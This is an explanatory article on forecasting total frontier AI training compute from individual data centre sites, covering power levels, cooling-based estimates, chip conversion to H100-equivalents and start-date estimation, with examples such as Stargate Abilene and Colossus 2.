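# How to forecast total frontier AI training compute from individual data centre plans and delays

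## What is being forecast, and why start from individual sites?

Frontier AI training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train the most capable AI models. The largest training runs need a hundred thousand or more specialised chips working together, and those chips need buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a city. Growth in training compute therefore depends on construction projects that usually take a year or more. A forecaster working from individual sites estimates what chips each data centre will hold and when it will start running, adds the sites up, and works out how large a training run the total allows. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes estimates for each site based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

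### Training runs, FLOP and H100-equivalents

In a training run, a developer feeds data to a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the very large set of numbers its behaviour depends on, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a multiplication joined to an addition counts as two operations, and a model's total includes the training of any earlier model it was built on. The largest run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was for Grok 4, a language model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers do not disclose every run, so larger ones may well exist.

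FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Chip types differ in speed, so forecasters convert them all into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one million of them as 2.3 million H100e. The unit compares only the chips' specified speeds, and two sites with the same H100e can train at different speeds because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

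Grok 4's training run illustrates how the two units relate. The run used about 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At peak speed, that many chips perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second and would take 29 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. If utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, were one third (a round number for illustration), the run would take just under three months.

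### IT power and facility power

Outsiders can rarely count the chips in a data centre, but they can more often estimate its electrical power, because cooling units and substations are visible from above and companies often announce projects in megawatts. A megawatt figure can refer to any of the nested levels that Epoch AI distinguishes: the AI chips, the servers that contain them, all the IT equipment, or the whole facility. IT power is the peak electrical power of the servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power adds cooling, power conversion and other overheads. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Where there is no better evidence, Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for everyone else.

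Mistaking facility power for IT power would overstate the number of chips at Stargate Abilene by more than 40%. Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight buildings in Texas where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Each building has about 103 MW of IT power and, on Epoch AI's preferred estimate, 147 MW of facility power. The eight buildings together have 824 MW of IT power and 1,176 MW of facility power. Crusoe, the company building the campus, has given its planned size as 1.2 GW, which is close to the facility power total.

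Company documents sometimes measure power at another level. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives "210 megawatts of compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2, its campus in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* converts this to 239 MW of IT power, assuming that the filing counted only the servers. All of these figures are capacities. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so figures for electricity actually used will look too small by comparison.

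### Why a campus opens in phases

A large campus is more like several projects than one, because each building can start running as soon as its own shell, cooling units, chips and interior work are in place and there is enough power for it. A phase is a building or group of buildings that starts running on its own date. The timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, has five phases.

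| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 |

Land clearing for the first two buildings had begun by the end of May 2024, so the first phase took about sixteen months, and the remaining buildings followed over another thirteen. Power also arrived in stages. An existing 200 MW substation (the equipment that connects a site to the grid) was enough for the first two buildings, but a larger 1 GW one was still unfinished in September 2025. Some rows of the table are less certain than others. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but it gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated those dates by assuming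 that Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had taken from a similar stage.

Press reports tend to give one number and one date for such a campus, and company announcements do not always describe the stages. Crusoe called Abilene "live" by the end of September 2025, when it had about an eighth of its eventual capacity. A forecast that counted the full million H100e from that date would have included half of it about a year too early.

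### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much compute is there?" has at least four answers, and the last of them is in a different unit from the others.

| Quantity | Example | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one site | Colossus 2 | 1.475 million H100e | 30 November 2026 |
| Capacity of all sites | World total in operation | about 16 million H100e | End of 2025 |
| Capacity available to one developer | OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | December 2025 |
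| Compute spent on one run | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

Colossus 2 was the largest known site at the end of November 2026, with 1,246 MW of IT power on Epoch AI's list. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. At peak speed, the site could do all the arithmetic in Grok 4's training in two days. Site figures are of little use without a date because they go out of date quickly. Three days earlier, the same list still showed Epoch AI's previous estimate for Colossus 2, which was 946 MW and 1.112 million H100e.

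A site's owner may use only part of its capacity, or none of it. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 but shares them with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. At Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, SpaceXAI uses none of the chips because Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take the entire capacity, about 276,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. These arrangements are often secret.

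Adding up the known sites does not give the world total either. The 99 sites on the list of 30 November 2026 totalled 15.7 GW of IT power, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of all AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total of 16 million H100e comes from chip sales instead. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) assumes that a chip starts operating one quarter after it is sold. A longer lag would lower the total.

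Most of that capacity is not in the hands of the companies that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has median estimates for five of them in December 2025:

- OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million)
- Google DeepMind, 1.58 million
- Anthropic, 1.19 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs, 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI, 0.62 million

Together they come to about 6.1 million, less than two fifths of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. DeepMind's parent, Google, owns a very large number of chips but rents many of them out or puts them to other uses, so the interval for DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

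A developer divides its compute among many uses, so a single training run gets only part of it. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for inference, which is running finished models for users. Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A large site may also run many jobs at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, then the largest site, could complete 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A developer can also network several campuses together for one run, although Epoch AI described this in June 2026 as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier scale. The largest run may therefore be smaller or larger than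 the largest site could support alone.

### From a site to a training run

A forecast based on sites has to pass through all four quantities, in this order:

1. Estimate the IT power of each site, phase by phase.
2. Convert the power into chips and the chips into H100e. The result depends heavily on the type of chip. At the end of November 2026 Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, while Abilene had more compute, 1,019,000 H100e, on only 824 MW.
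3. Give each phase a start date, with an allowance for slip, the time between the date once forecast and the date on which the phase starts running.
4. Add up the sites running on each date, and correct the total for sites missing from the list.
5. Estimate the share of that total which one developer can use.
6. Convert the share into a training run. The number of H100e assigned to the run, times the speed of an H100, times utilisation, times the length of the run in seconds, gives the run's size in FLOP.

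The last step can also be worked in reverse to give the feasibility date, which is the first date at which one developer could gather enough working chips for a training run of a given size. Abilene's first four steps are unusually well documented, and the fifth is simple because OpenAI is the only user. For most sites, at least one of these steps is a guess.

### What site plans add, and how far ahead they reach

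Forecasting from site plans takes much more work than extending a trend line, such as the growth of frontier training compute by about five times a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026). But site plans contain information about particular dates that a trend line lacks, because construction is visible roughly one to three years before the chips start running. In June 2026, for example, the record for computing capacity at a single site had been doubling every seven months. Based on the projects then under way, however, Epoch AI expected nothing meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and a return to the trend around the end of that year.

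Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed, which in practice limits most of its coverage of the future to two or three years. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is near that limit. State filings give 11 May 2028 as the completion date for its tenth building. In July 2026, Epoch AI added six months for installation and testing and listed the building for November 2028. Few sites have filings that reach so far ahead. Past 2028 or 2029, a total calculated from the December 2026 list will level off whatever the industry does, because the sites that would raise it are not yet under construction. Forecasts for later dates have to rely on trends or on announced projects that nobody has started to build.

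## How is the computing capacity of one site estimated?

Epoch AI finds a site, collects images, permits and company statements about it, and then works out the IT power, the number of chips and the capacity in H100e. When no company has published the power or the number of chips, the best evidence is usually the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the equipment must carry out of the building. According to Epoch AI, one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. The machinery needed to cool so much power usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

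### Finding the site

Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts. These often give only a city or county, so analysts have to search overhead images of the area. To find Amazon's reported data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, including new Amazon and Microsoft buildings near where they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

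Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top and stand around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which look like rows of plain boxes beside the building.
- A substation, which in the United States is an open grey lot full of electrical equipment. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

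A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The analyst also has to decide where a site ends. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart, even if they don't share a network. A list that uses a different boundary may give a different capacity for the same data centre.

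### What images, permits and company statements contain

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show when a company cleared the land and put up a building. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 cm, and recent images that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
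|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | Buildings, cooling units, generators and substations on one date | The chips inside, and buildings not yet begun |
| Air quality permit | Number and size of generators or gas turbines, sometimes the site plan | Power needs beyond the generators, and later changes of plan |
| Company statement | Power, chip type or number of chips | Often, which level of power the figure refers to |
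| Grid operator's plan | Electrical load that the operator expects | How much of the load is for buildings that will open soon |

Most large American sites have air quality permits because their diesel generators pollute the air. Adding up the capacity of the permitted generators gives a first estimate of a site's peak power, since operators often buy enough to keep everything running through a power cut. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly often well below peak power, so this estimate can be much too low.

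Permits can also lag behind what a company has installed. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that xAI's permits for Colossus 1 in Memphis were for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35. A forecaster who relied on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines.

Grid plans can instead overstate how much power a site will need in a given year. The regional grid operator MISO was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, updated on 25 July 2026, lists 737 MW of IT power for the first two buildings combined and a February 2027 opening for the second. Even with a peak PUE of 1.4, the two buildings would need only about 1,030 MW. The rest of the planned load may be a reserve for later buildings.

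### From cooling units to IT power

Epoch AI's cooling model is a set of statistical relationships fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst enters the type of unit and the features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space that the unit takes up. The model returns the amount of heat that one unit can remove, in megawatts. Two formulas complete the estimate:

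IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity should therefore be between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be between 1 and the peak PUE.

The default peak PUE of 1.4 is the rounded average of two published figures for large or AI-focused sites, 1.44 and 1.35. Hyperscalers have lower PUEs, which SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, puts at around 1.1 for Google and Meta and around 1.15 for Microsoft and Amazon. Those are averages for normal operation, and Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 is slightly higher because cooling has to work hardest in hot weather. The choice of PUE matters most when the only evidence is a facility power figure. For example,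 1,000 MW of facility power implies 833 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 but 714 MW at 1.4.

A permit for Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates about 30 MW per tower and 210.5 MW in total. The permit gives the towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute make one "cooling tower ton", and each ton is 4,396 W of heat. The permitted flow therefore equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

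With a cooling overhead of 1.1 (an assumption for this example), 210.5 MW of cooling would support 191 MW of IT power, and with Google's peak PUE of 1.2 the facility power would be 230 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated on 3 September 2026, gives each building only 79 MW of IT power, so applying the formulas mechanically to Omaha gives 2.4 times Epoch AI's own figure. To get from 210.5 to 79, the overhead would have to be about 2.7, far outside its possible range. Spare towers might explain part of the difference, but that is a guess. The permit confirms the step from fans to cooling capacity but provides no evidence for the step from cooling capacity to IT power.

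The model also works only if analysts identify the type of cooling correctly. When Epoch AI first analysed the Microsoft Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook the fans for evaporative cooling towers like those in Omaha, and the model returned 1.5 GW. They rejected this as unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes a sealed water loop in which 172 fans, each twenty feet across, blow air over metal fins. These fans are slightly wider than the ones in Omaha, but each removes much less heat because no water evaporates. In July 2026 Epoch AI put the first Fairwater building at 369 MW of IT power, so the mistaken figure was three to four times too high, depending on which level of power it referred to. The cooling model is no longer listed as a source for that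 site.

Epoch AI leaves Amazon's standard data centre out of the cooling model because the building has no obvious fans outside to count. Such a building can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips get hotter, but for now its omission is a serious gap, since Amazon owns the site with the second-highest IT power on the list of 30 November 2026. An analyst has to estimate the capacity of Amazon's buildings from other evidence.

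### From IT power to H100e

If a company has disclosed the number of chips, the calculation can start there and skip the cooling units. IT power is then the number of chips, times the server power per chip, times an IT overhead of 1.14 for the network switches and other equipment outside the servers. Epoch AI considers this more trustworthy than the cooling model, but the necessary disclosures are rarer. For most sites the calculation has to run the other way:

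Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. It is 1.53 for Nvidia's GB200 servers, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives 1.74. Epoch AI also applies this combined factor to servers from other makers, which assumes that a Google or Huawei server divides its power roughly as an Nvidia one does. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives Epoch AI's overall factor of 2.44, so only about 41% of a typical site's facility power reaches the AI chips.

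One building at Stargate Abilene, for example, uses Nvidia B200 chips in GB200 servers. Each chip has a rated power of about 1,200 W and a peak 8-bit speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1,200 W × 1.53 × 1.14 | 2,093 W |
| Number of chips | 103 MW ÷ 2,093 W | 49,200 |
| Peak speed | 49,200 × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.46 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Capacity | 2.46 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 124,000 H100e |

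Epoch AI's own figure is 127,000 H100e. It differs slightly because Epoch AI records 100,800 chips for a pair of Abilene buildings, or 50,400 each.

Two chip industry habits can each make this estimate wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets usually quote speeds "with sparsity", which means the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, so the estimate should use half the quoted speed. The name GB200 is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means a module containing two B200 chips, but Epoch AI finds that people who speak of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single B200s. A building's power capacity can help show which meaning is right. If each Abilene building had 50,000 of the double modules, it would need about 209 MW of IT power, twice what it has.

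### Six estimates for one Abilene building

Epoch AI has had the most evidence to compare at Abilene. It collected six estimates of one building's facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The chip model gives 146 MW (50,000 chips × 1,200 W per chip × 2.44).

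The lowest of the six estimates is 5% below the chosen value of 147 MW and the highest is 29% above it, so a reasonable analyst could have picked a figure a quarter higher, even at one of the best-documented sites in the world. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Crusoe's 2024 impact report is a source for both the power and the number of chips.

Later evidence favours Epoch AI's choice. Oracle put the six buildings it had delivered by September 2026 at 618 MW. As Epoch AI points out, that is exactly six times the 103 MW of IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. Oracle may have been quoting the design capacity. If so, its figure shows that the plan had not changed, but it is not a measurement of the equipment.

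### When nobody has disclosed the chips

Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a finished building. Where the companies have not named the chip, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, allowing for the usual one-quarter lag after sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. This reasoning could be circular, because Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership for xAI and Amazon draw on its own site analysis. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by using only the ownership data that does not depend on that analysis.

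Cooling equipment occasionally gives a clue to the type of chip. Later buildings at Abilene have the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI inferred that they hold the same number of servers, each using slightly more power, which fits Nvidia's newer B300.

The choice of chip can change the capacity estimate more than any error in the power estimate. At Omaha, where every building has 79 MW of IT power, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 H100e for the first building, 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, which opened around the end of June 2026. The same count of seven cooling towers can therefore lead to capacity estimates that differ by a factor of almost three, depending on when Google filled the building with chips.

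The differences between companies and countries are even larger. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* covers a site where Microsoft disclosed the chip type, and the cooling model and drone images helped estimate the power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei* cover Chinese sites. Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, and Zhangbei is thought to use the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules.

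| Site | Date of estimate | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1 November 2026 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 17 July 2026 | Nvidia B200 | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Google Omaha | 3 September 2026 | Several TPU generations | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger | 6 November 2026 | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
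| Alibaba Zhangbei | 14 July 2026 | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. A megawatt at Abilene supports more than six times as much computing capacity as a megawatt at Zhangbei.

A building may also be partly empty, which can't be seen from the cooling units outside. Epoch AI allows for this at Horinger by multiplying each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. It also excludes one of Horinger's three zones because the cooling there is too small for AI work.

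### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it could obtain the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference. These checks are weaker because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. A fair test would need sites that were not used in the tuning.

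Epoch AI is more cautious overall than those results. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a site estimated at 100 MW an 80% range of 71 to 140 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% range would need a factor of about 1.7.

The Federation of American Scientists' study also examines this method, though it is not a fully independent check because its author had worked on Epoch AI's site list as a research fellow. The study describes how an analyst identifies the cooling towers and chillers at Colossus 1, and reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published expected capacity of 300 MW. That range extends a factor of about 1.6 either side of its geometric mean of 316 MW, which is wider than the factor of 1.4 would suggest. It includes the published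 figure, but a forecaster could not use a range that wide to determine whether the site could support a given number of chips or twice as many.

The study also tried to infer power from the size of a substation. The local utility had labelled one planned substation at Colossus 1 as 150 MW, and another on the site looked about as large, so the author inferred that it was also 150 MW. The utility did plan to supply 150 MW through the second substation, although the labelled one was actually providing 142 MW. The method worked here because the utility had published the capacity of one substation for comparison. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are good for verifying construction and broadly estimating capacity, but not for exact figures. It partly accepts the objection, made by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz in late 2024, that the number and type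 of chips and their power use are hard to determine from images. The checks at Omaha and Abilene partly answer the objection about power, but Heim and Pilz are still largely right about the type of chip.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected 80% of its estimates of capacity in H100e to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value for sites that had been or would become the largest, and within a factor of 1.5 for all others. The range is narrower for the first group because companies disclose more about those sites and Epoch AI has studied them more closely.

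The uncertainty factor of 1.5 for ordinary sites looks too optimistic where the chips are unknown. If IT power is already uncertain by a factor of 1.4, and the errors in power and chips are independent, a combined factor of 1.5 allows for a chip error of only about 1.25. The chip error can be much larger, as at Zhangbei, where Epoch AI cut its estimate by a factor of about four, from about 130,000 H100e in the June 2026 data to 32,000 by 14 July. For such a site, a forecaster would do better to calculate the capacity for each plausible chip and assign each result a probability. A single wide range around a middle value would put most of the probability on capacities that none of the candidate chips would produce.

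## How is the start date of one site estimated?

Forecasters estimate a data centre's start date from its construction progress, because outsiders rarely see the day it starts running. They take the date the building reached its latest stage and add the time similar buildings took to get from that stage to operation. Epoch AI records three milestones for each large campus: the start of land clearing, the first sign of operation, and the date the campus reaches 1 GW of facility power. Most of the evidence about a start date comes from the stages between the first two milestones.

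### Stages visible from above

Land clearing is fairly easy to date because free low-resolution images are available about every three days, though clouds sometimes hide the site. Cooling and power equipment is visible only in high-resolution images, which are much scarcer. By late July 2026, more than two years after clearing began at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had five high-resolution images of the site. Months can pass between two such images, and a stage could have ended at any time in that gap.

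At the next stage, a building has foundations but nothing above ground. There is still little evidence of how fast it is being built, so Epoch AI usually uses the pace of earlier buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated on 19 October 2026, reports that Buildings 1–16 at Amazon's Indiana site took 22 months to go from early foundations to operation. Epoch AI added 22 months to May 2026, when it saw foundations for Buildings 19–32, and forecast that they would open on 17 March 2028. But the same page describes that land as still bare on 3 June 2026, with no foundations visible. If the June description is right, Epoch AI started the 22 months too early.

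The choice of which build time to use for comparison can move the estimated date by many months. For nine further buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin, Epoch AI assumed an average build time of two years, although the first building there took 33 months. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*, which covers a site in Mississippi, used that site's own slower build time of 2.25 years. This puts the last nine buildings in September 2028, although the project was expected to be complete by 2027.

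Once the roof is on, the equipment outside becomes the main evidence. On 8 September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW, but the gas turbines that would power the site were not fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked connected and there was little construction around them, so Epoch AI used 19 October as the date of first operation.

Running chips also give off heat, which a drone with an infrared camera can detect. Ordinary images can sometimes show whether equipment is running, too. In December 2025, some chillers at Alibaba Zhangbei seemed to have snow in their fan holes. Epoch AI inferred that those units were off, because warm air would have melted the snow. This note appears in Globaia's September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's dataset. At Abilene in March 2026, fewer cars were parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 than beside the first two, which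 suggested that the newer pair was not yet fully running.

The forecaster has to calculate when a site reaches 1 GW, because nothing visible marks that milestone. Total power is the IT power of the running buildings multiplied by the peak PUE. Because buildings open in groups, the total may jump well past 1 GW in a single step.

### The 150-day rule

Epoch AI's default is to add 150 days to the date on which the roof was complete. The 150 days allow for interior work, installing the racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after that time, Epoch AI postpones the date until there is evidence of both:

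Start date = the later of (roof completion + 150 days) and (cooling and power in place)

Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle show both parts of the rule. Their roofs were almost complete on 23 December 2025, and Epoch AI assumed they would take one more month. Adding 150 days gives about 21 June 2026, which was the date in Epoch AI's June 2026 data. But an image from early June showed generators and cooling equipment still under construction, so Epoch AI added four months and moved the date to 19 October. The latest sharp image of the site is still the one from June, so a rule of thumb is the only basis for counting the two buildings' 127 MW of IT power as running.

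Amazon's sites have enough dates to compare the rule with later estimates. One row comes from Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, updated on 15 July 2026.

| Buildings | Roof complete | Estimated operation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle 12–16 | 26 September 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 178 |
| Ridgeland 1–4 | 4 October 2025 | 15 May 2026 | 223 |
| New Carlisle 8–11 | 10 May 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 227 |
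| New Carlisle 17–18 | about 23 January 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 269 |
| Madison 6–7 | 4 June 2026 | 1 March 2027 (forecast) | 270 |

All the intervals are longer than 150 days, so the rule looks more like a fast case than a typical one, but the evidence is thin. For the groups of four or five buildings, the roof date is for only one building. Most dates are those of the first image that shows a change, and the change itself may have happened weeks earlier. Epoch AI also estimated some opening dates by analogy with earlier buildings, so the rows are not independent.

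A lack of power can delay the start of a finished building for much longer. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio houses many of its chips in large weatherproof tents powered by nearby gas plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated on 2 October 2026, describes five of the tents as structurally complete on 18 May. On 31 August, infrared video showed hot roof vents on Buildings 7–10 but not on 11 and 12. About 69% of the adjacent plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six buildings operating. Twelve more tents further north also looked finished but had no power. Six of those depend on a plant that is due in the third quarter of 2028, so they may stand idle for almost two years. For such a building, the power plant's schedule is a better basis for estimating the start date than the date the roof was finished.

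### Measured build times for gigawatt campuses

The next table lists three campuses that had reached 1 GW of facility power by the end of November 2026 and four that Epoch AI at some point expected to reach 1 GW or come close. The 1 GW dates are based on Epoch AI's figures for IT power, multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 at New Carlisle, 1.4 at Colossus 2 and 1.43 at Abilene. Epoch AI last updated the dates for Fairwater Atlanta on 17 July 2026.

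| Campus | Land clearing | First operation | Months to first operation | 1 GW | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 8 | 15 June 2026 | 16 |
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 16 | 1 November 2026 | 29 |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 16 | 23 March 2026 | 25 |
| Ridgeland | 24 February 2024 | 15 May 2026 | 27 | Not reached | – |
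| Fairwater Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 14 October 2025 | 30 | Not reached | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 16 April 2026 | 33 | Not reached | – |
| Meta Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 14 October 2025 | 42 | Not reached | – |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The range included unfinished sites, and its lower end was xAI's projection of 12 months for Colossus 2, which took nearly 16 months.

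The fastest and slowest sites in the table are both poor models for a new site. Colossus 2, the fastest, began with an existing building, so xAI did not have to build a shell for the first chips. Prometheus, the slowest, was not an AI project for most of its 42 months. GlobeSt, a property news site, reported in January 2026 that Meta had started it as a conventional data centre in 2017 and had not decided to use it for AI until early 2025. It first began operating less than a year after that decision.

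Published build times also differ in which stage they count as the end. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis's figure of six months to reach 200 MW at Colossus 2, compared with about 15 months for clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures are eight and 16 months, respectively. Six months after clearing began, Colossus 2 had enough chillers for 200 MW but not enough connected turbines, so SemiAnalysis may have counted to an earlier stage than Epoch AI did.

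### SynMax's stages and median dates

SynMax sells satellite monitoring of energy and data centre projects to investors and energy firms. Its articles are partly advertisements, but they contain dated forecasts that outsiders can check. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* describes weekly images of 886 campuses and milestones that run from land clearing to first structures to construction completion. The company also uses thermal drone flights to find out whether a finished building is running.

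SynMax also scores each project's progress every week as 0 (none), 1 (limited) or 2 (significant). Scores from before the first structure goes up count half as much as later ones, according to its *Vulcan the World's Only Weekly Observational Construction Intelligence Platform*. A run of zeros would be a sign of a stalled site long before any announcement.

SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gave median online dates for four buildings as of 23 April 2026. The last column here is the number of days from each building's latest milestone to its median online date.

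| Building | Latest milestone | Announced date | SynMax median | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMH-02-1 | First structures, 13 November 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 413 |
| DC01 | First structures, 3 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 20 April 2027 | 413 |
| CMH-02-2 | First structures, 24 March 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 11 May 2027 | 413 |
| CLT04 | Land clearing, 13 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 12 December 2027 | 639 |

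Three of the medians fall exactly 413 days after the first structures appeared. SynMax seems to have added one fixed interval to each date, even though the three buildings had taken 124, 181 and 31 days to get from clearing to first structures. Anyone with the images could copy this simple method, but it ignores how fast construction has progressed at a particular site.

The fixed interval may also be too short. Crusoe took 12 months at Abilene from the start of vertical construction to announcing that the first two buildings were operational, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crews worked there around the clock, yet SynMax's median for ordinary projects is only seven weeks longer. The difference may be small partly because SynMax mainly forecasts the completion of construction, which comes before operation.

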